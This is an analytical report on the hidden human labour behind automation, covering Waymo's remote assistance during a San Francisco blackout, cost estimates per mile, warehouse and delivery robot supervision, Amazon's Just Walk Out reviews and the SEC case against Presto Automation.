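| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, but a disabled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car later blocks one of their units |
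| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. Together they had 1,593 stoppages by the CPUC's two-minute definition. In more than 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused to disclose the number of stoppages, citing trade secrets. Waymo released it three weeks later.

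The 1,593 stops are a poor measure of the backlog. Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and its filing doesn't state how many confirmation requests the cars sent or how long those requests waited for an answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could handle most of the signals, with or without a confirmation, but the exceptions were enough to block streets.

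City records show 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks its staff didn't record many incidents because they were busy keeping services running. It also cautions that the records can't cleanly separate the harm the cars caused from the harm the power cut would have caused anyway.

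The surge also overloaded Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40 percent more 911 calls than usual. Each blocked street led to more calls just when Waymo's staff had the least time to answer them. At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. He sent five such messages in three hours.

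A shortage of agents explains much of this, but probably not all of it. The car near the substation was in the way almost three hours before the surge in requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the agents' advice. He also suspected that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and reassigning requests, which can make delays far worse than a shortage of staff alone would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a car at the back of a line achieved nothing until somebody cleared the one in front. Waymo has since told the city that it created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. This fits Smith's suspicion but doesn't prove that poor sorting caused the jams.

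Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". In a post that Smart Cities Dive quoted, he described it as "entirely foreseeable". Waymo called it a "novel challenge". Koopman has the better case, because Waymo knew that its cars could wait for an answer at dark signals and that a large power cut would darken many signals at once. Success in smaller outages was weak evidence that a large one would be manageable, since the number of requests rises with the area without power and the number of cars in it.

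Waymo representatives told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company had not suspended service sooner because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations and because PG&E's forecasts for restoring power had been too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its San Francisco ride service completed every trip that day. Tesla is a competitor, and its service used human drivers in cars with driver assistance. Putting a driver in each car avoids the queue for remote help, but it brings back the full labour cost that robotaxis are meant to save.

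### More agents, fewer cars or fewer questions

At the March hearing, a Waymo manager conceded that "we did not perform well", KTVU reported in *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster. They also withheld the ratio of remote agents to cars, although Waymo's letter to Senator Markey two weeks earlier had included the figures needed to estimate it.

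Supervisor Bilal Mahmood wanted Waymo to employ more people and be able to call on many more in an emergency. In the invented fleet, answering the 300 affected cars promptly would keep about 27 agents busy on top of the usual 12.5. With the same safety margin, the company would need a little over 50 agents on duty instead of 20. Most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day, so a company would prefer to have them on call, but they would have to start work within minutes. In San Francisco, less than an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service.

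The first version of California bill SB 1246 required one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles. A later analysis for the California Legislature describes an amendment that relaxed this to one for every five, which would have meant 600 Waymo agents on duty in February instead of about 70. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio does not account for how often the vehicles request help. This is right for normal days, when larger fleets also need fewer agents per vehicle. In a blackout, however, the extra work grows in proportion to the number of cars affected, so tying emergency staff to fleet size makes sense, even if one in five is arbitrary.

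SB 1246 became law on 30 September 2026, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy (2026). A digest published by CalMatters describes a duty to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. That would prevent a shortage of connections but would not ensure that enough staff are available to answer.

Suspending service needs no extra agents, but it works slowly. The cars still have to reach a depot or a parking place, and on the way they may meet the same dark junctions and send more requests. This may be why the city's reports peaked in the two hours after Waymo's suspension. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner.

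Waymo had early warning of a storm on 18 November 2026. It said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing its Bay Area service at around 11 am, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026). Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). An earthquake would give no such warning, and it might cut power, damage roads and start fires at the same time. SFMTA therefore asked the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a company's fleet grows, and to have companies rehearse them with the city.

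In January, the CPUC asked companies about the blackout. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposal from September, covered matters such as permits, exemptions and airports. It had no section on emergency plans or remote staffing, but it left the wider proceeding open.

Waymo's main technical response was to make its cars request remote help less often. It wrote in its blog post that it was refining the confirmation checks "to match our current scale". The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there use this information at dark traffic signals. A Waymo product director told the hearing that in such cases "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

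This is far cheaper than hiring hundreds of agents, and it makes sense for the part of the question that all the cars share. If 300 cars need to know whether the power is out, one person can answer for all of them. But an agent looking at a particular junction might also notice a police officer directing traffic, as officers were at many junctions during the blackout, and a message to the whole fleet can't include such details. Waymo has not published how often an agent's answer kept a car from entering a dark junction at the wrong moment, so outsiders can't tell how much the checks improved safety.

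Reducing the number of questions about dark signals also does not help with mass stoppages that have other causes. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio park. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that some ran out of power and needed a tow truck. Remote agents could not have moved those cars, even if they had responded immediately.

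## What does human assistance cost a robotaxi service?

Remote assistance probably cost Waymo between 5 and 15 cents a mile in early 2026, a small part of what a robotaxi costs to run. The range is wide because the cost depends on what the agents earn. The people who clean, charge and rescue the cars almost certainly cost more.

### Cents per mile

The calculation needs only two numbers:

assistance cost per mile = hourly cost of an agent ÷ fleet miles per agent-hour

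Waymo's figures for February 2026 give about 340 miles driven for each hour that an agent is on duty. At that rate, assistance costs 8.8 cents a mile if an agent costs $30 an hour, and 2.9 cents a mile if an agent costs $10.

Both hourly costs are assumptions, because public pay figures for remote agents are scarce, though figures for depot workers are easier to find. Hertz's *Autonomous Vehicle Depot Operator*, a job advertisement, offers $25 an hour or more for preparing Uber's robotaxis in Mountain View, California. Ami Arroyo's *Autonomous Vehicle Base Operations Associate* (2026) offers $29 for similar work in San Francisco. An American remote agent, who must pass driving checks and regular tests, might plausibly earn about $30. Waymo's Philippine agents work for outside vendors, so the $10 is a guess at the vendor's hourly charge, which has to cover supervisors and offices as well as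 wages.

An American employer also pays more than the wage. Suppose taxes and benefits add 30 percent. Holidays, sick leave and training mean the company pays for 1.2 hours for every hour on duty, and supervision adds another 15 percent. An agent paid $30 an hour then costs about $54 per hour on duty. Waiting between requests needs no extra allowance, because the 340 miles already cover all the time on duty.

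| Assumption | Cost per hour on duty | Cost per mile | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine vendor's charge | $10 | 2.9 cents | $0.29 |
| American wage alone | $30 | 8.8 cents | $0.88 |
| American wage with overheads | $54 | 15.9 cents | $1.59 |
| Half Philippine, half American with overheads | $32 | 9.4 cents | $0.94 |

The last row is closest to how Waymo staffs the work. If Waymo still had only 70 agents on duty when its cars reached six million miles a week in November, that cost would have fallen to about 6 cents a mile.

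The consultancy BCG thinks the total cost of a robotaxi in the United States could fall to 80 cents per kilometre, or about $1.29 a mile. Remote assistance at 9.4 cents a mile would be 7 percent of that.

### What Waymo saves by hiring in the Philippines

Under the same assumptions, an all-American staff would cost Waymo about $13.5 million a year more than its present mix, or 6.5 cents a mile. CleanTechnica's *Waymo's Remote Operations Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* plays down saving money as a motive. Citing anonymous sources, it attributes the choice to Philippine data protection law, several independent internet cables and workers who know vehicle systems and speak good English. These could explain why Waymo chose the Philippines over another country with low wages, but not why it went abroad, since it also runs centres in Arizona and Michigan. The time difference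 is a better argument for going abroad, because a daytime shift in Manila covers the evening and night in California.

Senator Markey's office calls using overseas agents a "risky practice". If Congress banned it, Waymo's extra cost would be a little less than the $15 million to $30 million that BCG estimates for starting service in one new American city. Waymo could therefore afford a ban, though the extra cost would grow with its fleet.

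### The George Washington University cost model

*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) examined the whole frontline workforce. Kaplan's dissertation, *AI Behind the Wheel*, explains that this was necessary because earlier forecasts of robotaxi costs were imprecise about both the price of the technology and the labour needed to run a service.

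The researchers modeled the costs of a conventional taxi service and a robotaxi service by adding up the component costs of each. They observed robotaxi services open to customers, interviewed 27 experts on operations and regulation, and studied company documents. Nurullaeva also used a program to automatically extract data from existing taxi companies, according to GW Engineering's *Rethinking the Road* (2024).

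They found that labour remains a significant cost for robotaxis, but a robotaxi still costs less to operate than a conventional taxi. How much the cars are used matters most. The Eno Center for Transportation, a research organisation, also stresses the high fixed costs of the vehicles and their digital infrastructure. If a robotaxi has fixed costs of $40,000 a year and drives 70,000 miles a year, roughly the average for Waymo's fleet in February, those costs come to 57 cents a mile. At half the mileage, they come to $1.14. The difference is about six times the estimated cost of remote assistance, so a company may gain more by finding passengers for quiet hours than by reducing its remote staff.

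Kaplan and colleagues also found that costs are very sensitive to staffing when each worker covers few vehicles, but that companies reach economies of scale fairly quickly. If an agent costs $30 an hour, one agent for every two cars costs $15 per car-hour, one for every 20 costs $1.50, and one for every 40 costs 75 cents. Going from two cars to 20 therefore saves $13.50 per car-hour, while going from 20 to 40 saves only another 75 cents. The first version of California's SB 1246, with one agent for every three cars, would have turned a minor expense into a major one, at $10 per car-hour, or 83 cents a mile at 12 mph.

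An attendant in every car would cost still more, about $2.50 a mile at the same wage and speed. In an October 2021 survey for the dissertation, 1,694 people around Washington, D.C., would on average pay extra for an automated ride only if an attendant was on board. Few of them could have tried a driverless taxi by then.

According to the cost study, a shift from conventional taxis to robotaxis would reduce the number of frontline jobs by 57 to 76 percent. The remaining jobs would tend to pay better, but displaced drivers would not necessarily get them.

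Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said "we haven't eliminated jobs in those markets" where the company has operated for a few years (Fortune, 2026). The study estimates what would happen if robotaxis took over the work, so her statement doesn't contradict it. A few thousand cars in a growing market could leave total employment unchanged for some time, and cheaper rides could lead people to travel more.

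### The rest of the workforce

Removing the driver also separates tasks that one person used to do. *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026) compares roles and tasks across the whole taxi system and identifies three patterns of change, called distributing, consolidating and scaffolding. Splitting up the driver's old job is a clear case of distributing. A remote agent who both answers riders' questions and helps the car seems to be a case of consolidating. Scaffolding presumably means work that supports the automation itself.

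Automation adds work of that kind. In their 2023 study, Kaplan and colleagues found that technicians had to run software start-up procedures and regularly download the data the cars collected. Mechanics maintained sensors and computers as well as brakes and tyres. Some companies still employed dispatchers to spread the cars around the service area, although software matched each car to its rider.

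Depots probably employ more people than remote assistance does. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an 80,000-square-foot depot for Waymo cars in Nashville would have about 70 full-time workers in total. Waymo has 70 remote agents on duty at a time, out of perhaps 300 on the payroll, so five depots of this size would employ more people than its entire remote assistance operation.

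Their cost per mile depends on how many cars each depot serves. At $25 an hour plus 30 percent for taxes and benefits, 70 workers cost about $4.7 million a year. Their labour would cost 17 cents a mile if they looked after 400 cars with Waymo's average mileage, and 34 cents if they looked after 200. The numbers of cars are guesses, but both costs are well above the 9.4 cents a mile for remote assistance.

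Accounts of the work differ sharply. Former Lyft drivers at a Nashville depot praised its regular hours, but Lyft, which runs the depot, had arranged the interviews. An anonymous worker in San Francisco described a chaotic workplace run by the contractor Transdev, which hires people without job interviews, according to *The People Maintaining Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Being Treated Horribly, Insider Claims* (Wilkins, 2026). Neither account is necessarily typical. Hiring without interviews saves money at first, but it may lead to more turnover and training.

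Companies would like to automate some of this work too. An expert interviewed by Kaplan and colleagues in 2022 or early 2023 imagined cars driving themselves to a charger or through a car wash every night. Waymo has since advertised for an engineer to use robotics for charging, interior cleaning and vehicle inspection.

A single field rescue costs far more than a remote answer, but the total cost is low if rescues are rare. Gioino (2026) reports in *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* that a DoorDash worker in Atlanta was offered $11.25 to close the door of a Waymo car. Drivers on Honk, a towing app, have received up to $24 for the same task and up to $80 for a tow. Some of these drivers spend up to an hour looking for the car.

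At the estimated 94 cents per trip, $24 would pay for remote assistance on about 25 trips, and $80 would pay for about 85. An agent who can get a car moving again, or persuade a departing passenger to shut the door, therefore saves far more than a minute of the agent's time costs. A Waymo spokesperson said that door problems were "not too common". If one trip in 100 ended with an $11.25 door call, these calls would add an average of 11 cents per trip.

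### How a service can have fewer remote drivers than cars

A company could instead have remote drivers control its cars for whole trips. This needs much more labour, but still less than putting a driver in every car. *Human in the Loop Automation* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) analyses such a service mathematically, and *Essays on On-Demand Transportation Services* (Yang, 2023) sets out the model in detail.

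When a customer requests a ride, the platform chooses the nearest idle car and assigns any free driver to it. The driver steers the car to the customer and then to the destination, parks it, and can then take over another car anywhere in the city. If no driver is free, the customer gives up.

A conventional service becomes inefficient when nearly all its cars are busy. The nearest idle car may be far away, so its driver spends a long time reaching the customer instead of carrying passengers. Longer pick-ups leave fewer cars idle, which makes the next pick-ups longer still, a cycle economists call a wild goose chase. A service with fewer drivers than cars always has some idle cars, so one of them is likely to be close to the next customer.

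Yang uses a formula in which the average pick-up time is *s*/√(*i* + 1), where *s* is the average trip time and *i* is the number of idle cars. In one of Yang's examples, the service has 4,000 cars, trips take ten minutes and customers make 500 requests a minute. The formula gives these results when every driver is busy:

| | 4,000 drivers | 3,500 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Idle cars | 0 | 500 |
| Average pick-up time | 10 minutes | 27 seconds |
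| Driver time per customer | 20 minutes | 10 minutes 27 seconds |
| Trips completed per minute | 200 | 335 |

Removing 500 drivers lets the service complete two thirds more trips per minute at full load, but only when cars are scarce relative to demand. In Yang's simulation with 12,000 cars and the same demand, 8,000 drivers provided about the same service as 12,000. In large systems with plenty of cars, a company can do without at least half of the drivers with little loss of service.

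The comparison may overstate the benefits of remote driving, because conventional platforms can also prevent wild goose chases, for example by refusing to match customers with distant cars. The idle cars are expensive to own, so the company saves on wages partly by spending more on vehicles.

Remote driving also has a minimum labour cost that remote assistance avoids. Every minute with a passenger on board takes a minute of a driver's time, no matter how the company shares out its drivers. At $30 an hour, the 10 minutes and 27 seconds in the example cost $5.23, about six times the 88 cents per trip that Waymo's assistance would cost at the same wage. The model therefore supports remote driving as a cheaper form of conventional taxi service, particularly where software can't yet drive alone, but it doesn't show that remote driving can compete with a car that seldom needs help.

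### Was Kyle Vogt right that further cuts would save little?

In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wrote that agents were helping its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time and argued that at that level "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", according to Gizmodo. He was responding to critical press coverage, so he had a reason to play down the help. But he had taken a similar view a year earlier, answering "Why?" when an interviewer asked about eventually removing the remote staff, according to The Drive.

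Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At a wage of $30 an hour, that comes to $1.50 to $2.00 per car-hour, at least 93 percent less than the $30 that a driver in each car would cost. Halving the remote staff would have saved another 75 cents to a dollar per car-hour, or 6 to 8 cents a mile at 12 mph.

Halving the requests would have saved less than that, because a company needs spare agents for busy moments. In the invented fleet of 3,000 vehicles from the staffing calculations above, it would reduce the number of agents on duty from 20 to 12, rather than to ten. Most of Cruise's labour cost also came from other jobs. Remote assistants made up between a seventh and a fifth of its 1.5 operations workers per car, so eliminating requests entirely would have left at least four fifths of those jobs in place.

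Vogt's argument weakens as a fleet grows. For a fleet of 400 cars, each in service 16 hours a day, saving 75 cents to a dollar per car-hour is worth roughly $2 million a year, which might not pay for the engineers needed to achieve it. With 40,000 cars, the same saving is worth about $200 million a year, while the software costs little more to develop. He was probably right about Cruise in 2023, but a company planning for tens of thousands of cars has a much stronger reason to reduce requests for help.

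### Other reasons to want fewer requests

A request also costs money if the car stands still while it waits. In February, Waymo's cars made about 1.2 trips per hour in service, assuming an average speed of 12 mph. At an assumed fare of $20, that is about $24 an hour in fares. A car that stood still for 2 to 4 percent of its service time would lose 48 to 96 cents of that if it could otherwise have filled the time with trips. The agent's time on those requests would cost 60 cents to $1.20 an hour, so delay could nearly double the cost of each request. The loss is smaller if the car keeps moving while it waits, or if it has no passenger to collect.

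Growth makes recruitment harder even if the cost per mile stays low. At Waymo's February ratio, 30,000 cars would need 700 agents on duty and about 3,000 on the payroll. Economies of scale would reduce the number of agents somewhat, but expansion would still be easier if the cars requested help less often.

Frequent requests can also damage a company's reputation. Waymo sells rides in self-driving cars, and Markey's investigation shows how quickly questions about remote staff can become questions about whether the cars are really autonomous. This damage is hard to estimate in dollars, but paying agents less does not reduce it.

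Preparing for a surge may cost more than any type of ordinary request. The hypothetical fleet of 3,000 vehicles would need about 30 extra agents to respond promptly to requests from 300 cars in a blackout. Keeping those agents on duty all year at $54 an hour, rather than on call, would cost $14 million, or nearly 7 cents a mile at Waymo's average mileage. On an ordinary day, a 30-second check of a dark traffic light costs only 25 cents in wages, so the company has little reason to eliminate these checks until it has to plan for hundreds of simultaneous requests.

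## How much human help sits behind warehouse robots, delivery robots and automated shops?

One remote worker can cover 20 or more warehouse robot arms, according to a company that sells the service. At the other extreme, Presto Automation sold restaurants a drive-through AI system that at first needed a person to enter every order. Few companies publish figures on how much human help their systems need.

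### One failed pick

A picking arm lifts items out of a bin and puts them into a box or onto a conveyor. Cameras photograph the bin, and software chooses where the gripper or suction cup should take hold. If the software can't identify an item or find a good grasp, the arm stops and the system sends an image to a remote worker. The worker marks a point to grip, and the arm tries again.

Plus One Robotics, which sells software that lets people help warehouse robots remotely, calls its remote workers "crew chiefs". According to Robotics 24/7, the software sends a request whenever its confidence in a pick falls below a threshold. Some requests are trivial. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, a worker sees a picture of an empty blue tote and clicks "Empty", and the arm moves on to the next tote.

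Three numbers determine how many arms would keep one worker busy all the time:

arms per worker = 3,600 ÷ (picks per hour × share needing help × handling time in seconds)

If a robot arm attempts 600 picks an hour and 1 percent of them need ten seconds of help each, it sends six requests an hour and uses one minute of a worker's time. Sixty such arms would fill the worker's hour.

| Share of picks needing help | Requests per arm per hour | Arms per worker at 10 seconds each | Arms per worker at 30 seconds each |
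|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 120 | 40 |
| 1% | 6 | 60 | 20 |
| 3% | 18 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 2 |

Plus One says a crew chief can control "20 or more robots simultaneously". That is plausible if about 1 percent of picks need a ten-second answer, and barely possible at 3 percent, but Plus One gives neither the share of picks that need help nor the time each answer takes. The company also claims more than 99 percent pick accuracy (Robotics 24/7, *Plus One Robotics reaches 1 billion picks across robot fleet*), but this figure describes the results after crew chiefs have helped, so an arm that needed help with every tenth pick could be just as accurate.

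### Why a company wouldn't keep the worker fully busy

An arm can't pick while it waits for an answer. The next table shows what happens as one worker covers more of the arms in the example, assuming requests arrive at random and handling times vary around ten seconds.

| Arms per worker | Share of time the worker is busy | Average wait before the worker starts | Picks lost per arm per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
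| 20 | 33% | 4 seconds | 14 |
| 40 | 64% | 15 seconds | 24 |
| 60 | 90% | 54 seconds | 58 |

When one remote worker covers 60 robot arms, the arms lose almost 3,500 picks an hour, nearly the output of six arms. When three workers cover 20 arms each, the loss falls to about 840. The two extra workers save more than 2,600 picks an hour, which is probably worth their wages even though each of the three is idle two thirds of the time. A warehouse that wants few people per robot therefore has more reason to reduce failed picks than to keep its remote workers busier.

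A small laboratory test found a similar trade-off. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) describes robots that push objects in a crowded space while a person guides their planning. The researchers ran each of 20 random scenes twice with the person guiding one robot and twice with the person guiding four at once. The success rate was 70 percent with one robot and 60 percent with four. Each condition had only 40 attempts, so the difference is four successes and could easily be chance.

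The saving in labour was much larger. With a limit of five minutes per attempt, 20 scenes take up to 100 minutes of the person's time when done one at a time, and up to 25 minutes in groups of four. At those limits, the person achieved about 8 successes an hour with one robot and 29 with four. A warehouse might accept a lower success rate in exchange for that saving, provided a failed attempt has only minor consequences.

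Some failures need a person on site. According to Plus One Robotics, a crew chief may notice a torn suction cup before anyone in the building does and ask the maintenance staff to replace it. If each arm in the example needed a five-minute visit every four hours, the visits would take 75 seconds of labour per arm per hour, which is more than the remote help takes. A ratio of 20 or 60 arms per remote worker leaves out this work, just as a robotaxi company's count of remote agents leaves out the crews who fetch stranded cars.

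### What Amazon has published about its robots

Amazon's researchers have described failures in more detail than most vendors do, but give no ratio of workers to robots. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes Robin, an arm that takes packages from a pile on a conveyor and places them on small mobile robots. Sometimes the software finds no suitable pick, perhaps because the arm would collide with something. The arm also sometimes drops a package or picks up two at once by mistake.

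These failures differ in how easily the software can detect them. If it finds no suitable pick, it can request help immediately. If the arm lifts two packages and the sensors register only one, the software has no reason to send a request, and someone later in the process has to deal with the extra package. Lowering the confidence threshold would reduce requests but could increase these undetected errors.

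Amazon's stowing robot does the opposite job, packing items into the bins of fabric shelving units called pods. *Stow* (2025) analyses 100,000 attempts in a large working warehouse. In an "unproductive" attempt, the robot fails to insert the item but keeps a secure grip on it and returns it to a buffer for another try. Such a failure wastes time but needs no human help, which is one reason a robot's failure rate can be much higher than its request rate.

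People checked the outcome of all 100,000 attempts, which would take about 280 hours assuming ten seconds per check. They also recorded problems that could cause trouble once the pod moved, such as an item hanging out of its bin or an elastic band that hadn't closed properly. Automatic tracking alone therefore wasn't enough to measure how well the robot worked. These checks were for evaluation, so they don't show how much labour the robot needs on a normal day.

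### Pavement delivery robots

A pavement delivery robot is a small wheeled vehicle that carries meals or groceries at low speed. When the software can't continue, remote staff may drive the robot directly, which takes longer than marking a grasp point. To compete with human couriers, the company therefore needs each operator to cover many robots.

Executives of the delivery company Coco told the investment research firm Sacra that "every autonomous vehicle company today has somebody watching," according to Sacra's *Robots per Operator Drive Delivery Profitability*. Coco's key measure is the number of robots that one operator can safely cover, because the operator's cost per delivery falls as that number rises. If an operator costs $30 an hour and a delivery takes half an hour, the operator costs $15 per delivery with one robot, $1.50 with ten and 75 cents with 20. Even 75 cents is an eighth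 of a $6 delivery fee, whereas remote assistance at Waymo probably costs about a twentieth of a $20 fare.

Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots* reports Starship's claim that its robots run autonomously more than 99 percent of the time, and Serve's target of having remote operators drive less than 5 percent of its miles. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of time and the second is a share of miles.

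At 1 percent of the time, or 36 seconds an hour per robot, one Starship operator could in principle help 100 robots. But Starship could be counting as autonomous any time when an operator watches a robot without touching the controls, or when a robot waits for an answer. At Serve, a limit of 5 percent of miles would allow 20 robots per operator if the robots drove equally fast under remote control. If they go only half as fast, those miles take up 9.5 percent of the driving time, and one operator can handle only ten or eleven robots. Remote driving probably is slower, since operators take over in difficult places.

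*The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot*, an anonymous essay on Starship and Serve, argues that a company can't choose how many robots each operator covers, because this depends on how often the robots need help. It adds that a rainstorm can confuse every robot in a city at once, much as San Francisco's blackout did with robotaxis. But a company does have some control over the ratio, because it sets the threshold at which a robot requests help and can take robots off the streets when rain is forecast.

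### Robots that a person operates throughout

Some robots need a person for the whole task. *Teleoperated Omni-directional Dual Arm Mobile Manipulation Robotic System with Shared Control* (2026) describes a wheeled robot with two arms that removes misplaced items from shop shelves. An operator wearing a virtual reality headset controls it remotely. Software takes over for the final approach to the item, because the operator's limited view makes this part slow. The robot's soft gripper couldn't reliably hold anything less than seven centimetres across, so some common groceries would still need a shop worker.

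Here a person does most of the work and the software helps with the hardest few seconds, which is nearly the reverse of the arrangement in a warehouse. Each robot needs one operator the whole time it is running.

The same limit would apply to a household humanoid operated remotely. If the robot takes half an hour to fold the laundry, the operator must work for at least half an hour, which costs $15 at $30 an hour or $5 at $10 an hour. Remote control is usually slower than doing the job by hand, so it saves money only if the operator earns much less than a local cleaner would. A developer may still accept a loss on these sessions because the recordings can help train software to do the work later.

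A customer watching a robot fold shirts can't easily tell whether a person is controlling it. The same is true of software that charges for groceries or takes an order, and several disputes about automation have been about whether a person was in control.

### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

In a shop with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers take what they want and leave without visiting a till. Cameras and sensors detect when a hand touches a product, and software adds it to that shopper's bill. Amazon opened the first of these shops in 2018 and later put the system into dozens of small Go shops and some of its larger Fresh supermarkets.

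In May 2023, the news site The Information reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system as of mid-2022. Their jobs included labelling images and videos to train the software, and double-checking some transactions. The story also said, as quoted by Retail Insight Network, that the system needed "about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales". Amazon's internal target was between 20 and 50 reviews per 1,000 sales.

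The story got little attention until April 2024, when Amazon began removing the system from its Fresh supermarkets. The story then spread widely, often as the claim that people in India were watching shoppers and adding up their bills. Theo Wayt of The Information described this as an example of how online media distort information in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024).

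Even careful retellings changed what "700 reviews per 1,000 sales" meant. Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon's checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review* reports that workers verify "up to 700 out of every 1,000" sales. But if each doubtful sale received two reviews, 700 reviews would cover only 350 sales, or 35 percent of the total, not 70 percent.

Amazon called the reports "erroneous". Amazon (2024) wrote that "associates don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts" and said that its staff label shopping data to improve the software. Amazon also disputed the number of workers in India, according to Wayt, but acknowledged that they validated some transactions. In a statement reported by Outsource Accelerator, it said they did this for a small minority of visits, when the software was unsure.

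Amazon denied that people watched live video to produce bills, but not that they checked recordings after the shopper had left. Fortune (2024) reported that receipts arrived between a few minutes and several hours after the visit, which left time for such checks. The delay doesn't prove that a person was involved, because the software may also have needed time.

A "small minority" of visits is hard to reconcile with 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, unless the rate fell sharply after mid-2022 or the reviews included work that did not affect customers' bills. A fall is plausible, because Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice president, told GeekWire that human involvement had gone down as the algorithms became more accurate. He said this was "the only reason" Amazon could open so many of the shops at the same time. The human work, whether labelling or checking bills, must therefore once have been large enough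 to limit how fast Amazon could open shops. Amazon has not published a review rate for 2022 or later, so The Information's figure is the best available evidence for that period.

The reported rate of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales wouldn't necessarily have made the shops uneconomic, because Amazon could still have saved on labour. If a review takes two minutes and labour costs $10 an hour, reviews at that rate cost about 23 cents per sale. At 50 reviews per 1,000 sales, they cost less than 2 cents per sale. A cashier who earns $20 an hour and spends two minutes on each customer costs 67 cents per sale. However, Amazon also had to pay for the cameras and sensors.

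Accounts of why Amazon removed the system from its supermarkets differ. Retail Insight Network attributes the removal to labelling that took too much labour and improved the software too little. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* also reports that the system improved more slowly than Amazon had expected. Kumar instead cited the cost of equipping a large shop and customers' wish to see a running total, which Amazon's smart shopping trolleys provide. All of these may have contributed, but Kumar's explanation fits better with the fact that Amazon kept expanding the system in small shops, from more than 140 third-party locations in April 2024 to more than 360 in five countries by 2026.

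In January 2026, Amazon announced that it would close all its Go and Fresh shops, including the last 14 Go shops that Fortune (2026) counted. Amazon wrote that it had not found "the right economic model needed for large-scale expansion", but did not mention human review.

### Presto Automation's drive-through orders

The evidence about Presto is much firmer, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, obtained its internal messages. Presto sold restaurants Presto Voice, a product meant to take drive-through orders by speech recognition. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed the product eliminated "human order taking".

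According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology couldn't process any order without a human worker. Software turned the customer's speech into text, which appeared on the screen of a worker at another site, often in the Philippines or India. The worker typed the order into the restaurant's system, and the software then turned the confirmation into speech for the customer.

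Presto nevertheless reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 percent. It counted an intervention only if the restaurant's own staff had to step in, so help from remote workers did not count.

| Version of Presto Voice | Orders in which a remote worker took part | What Presto reported |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's technology, from November 2021 | Unknown; Presto itself lacked a detailed understanding | 95–99% "automated order completion" |
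| Presto's own, from September 2022 | 100% | More than 95% "non-intervention" |
| Presto's improved version, on trial from June 2023 | About 70% | In late 2023, that over 70% of orders needed a remote worker |

The rates were too high even by Presto's own definition. In December 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation, Presto disclosed that restaurants using its own technology completed an average of 85 percent of orders without their staff stepping in. Only some restaurants reached 95 percent.

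One executive had warned colleagues in October 2022 against the phrase "automation rate", because customers would take it to mean that nobody supervised the system. Another had objected in January 2023 that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors without telling them that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto settled with the SEC in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed not to break the same rules again. It paid no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on corporate liability. The SEC took account of Presto's poor finances and its later corrections. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares before the settlement.

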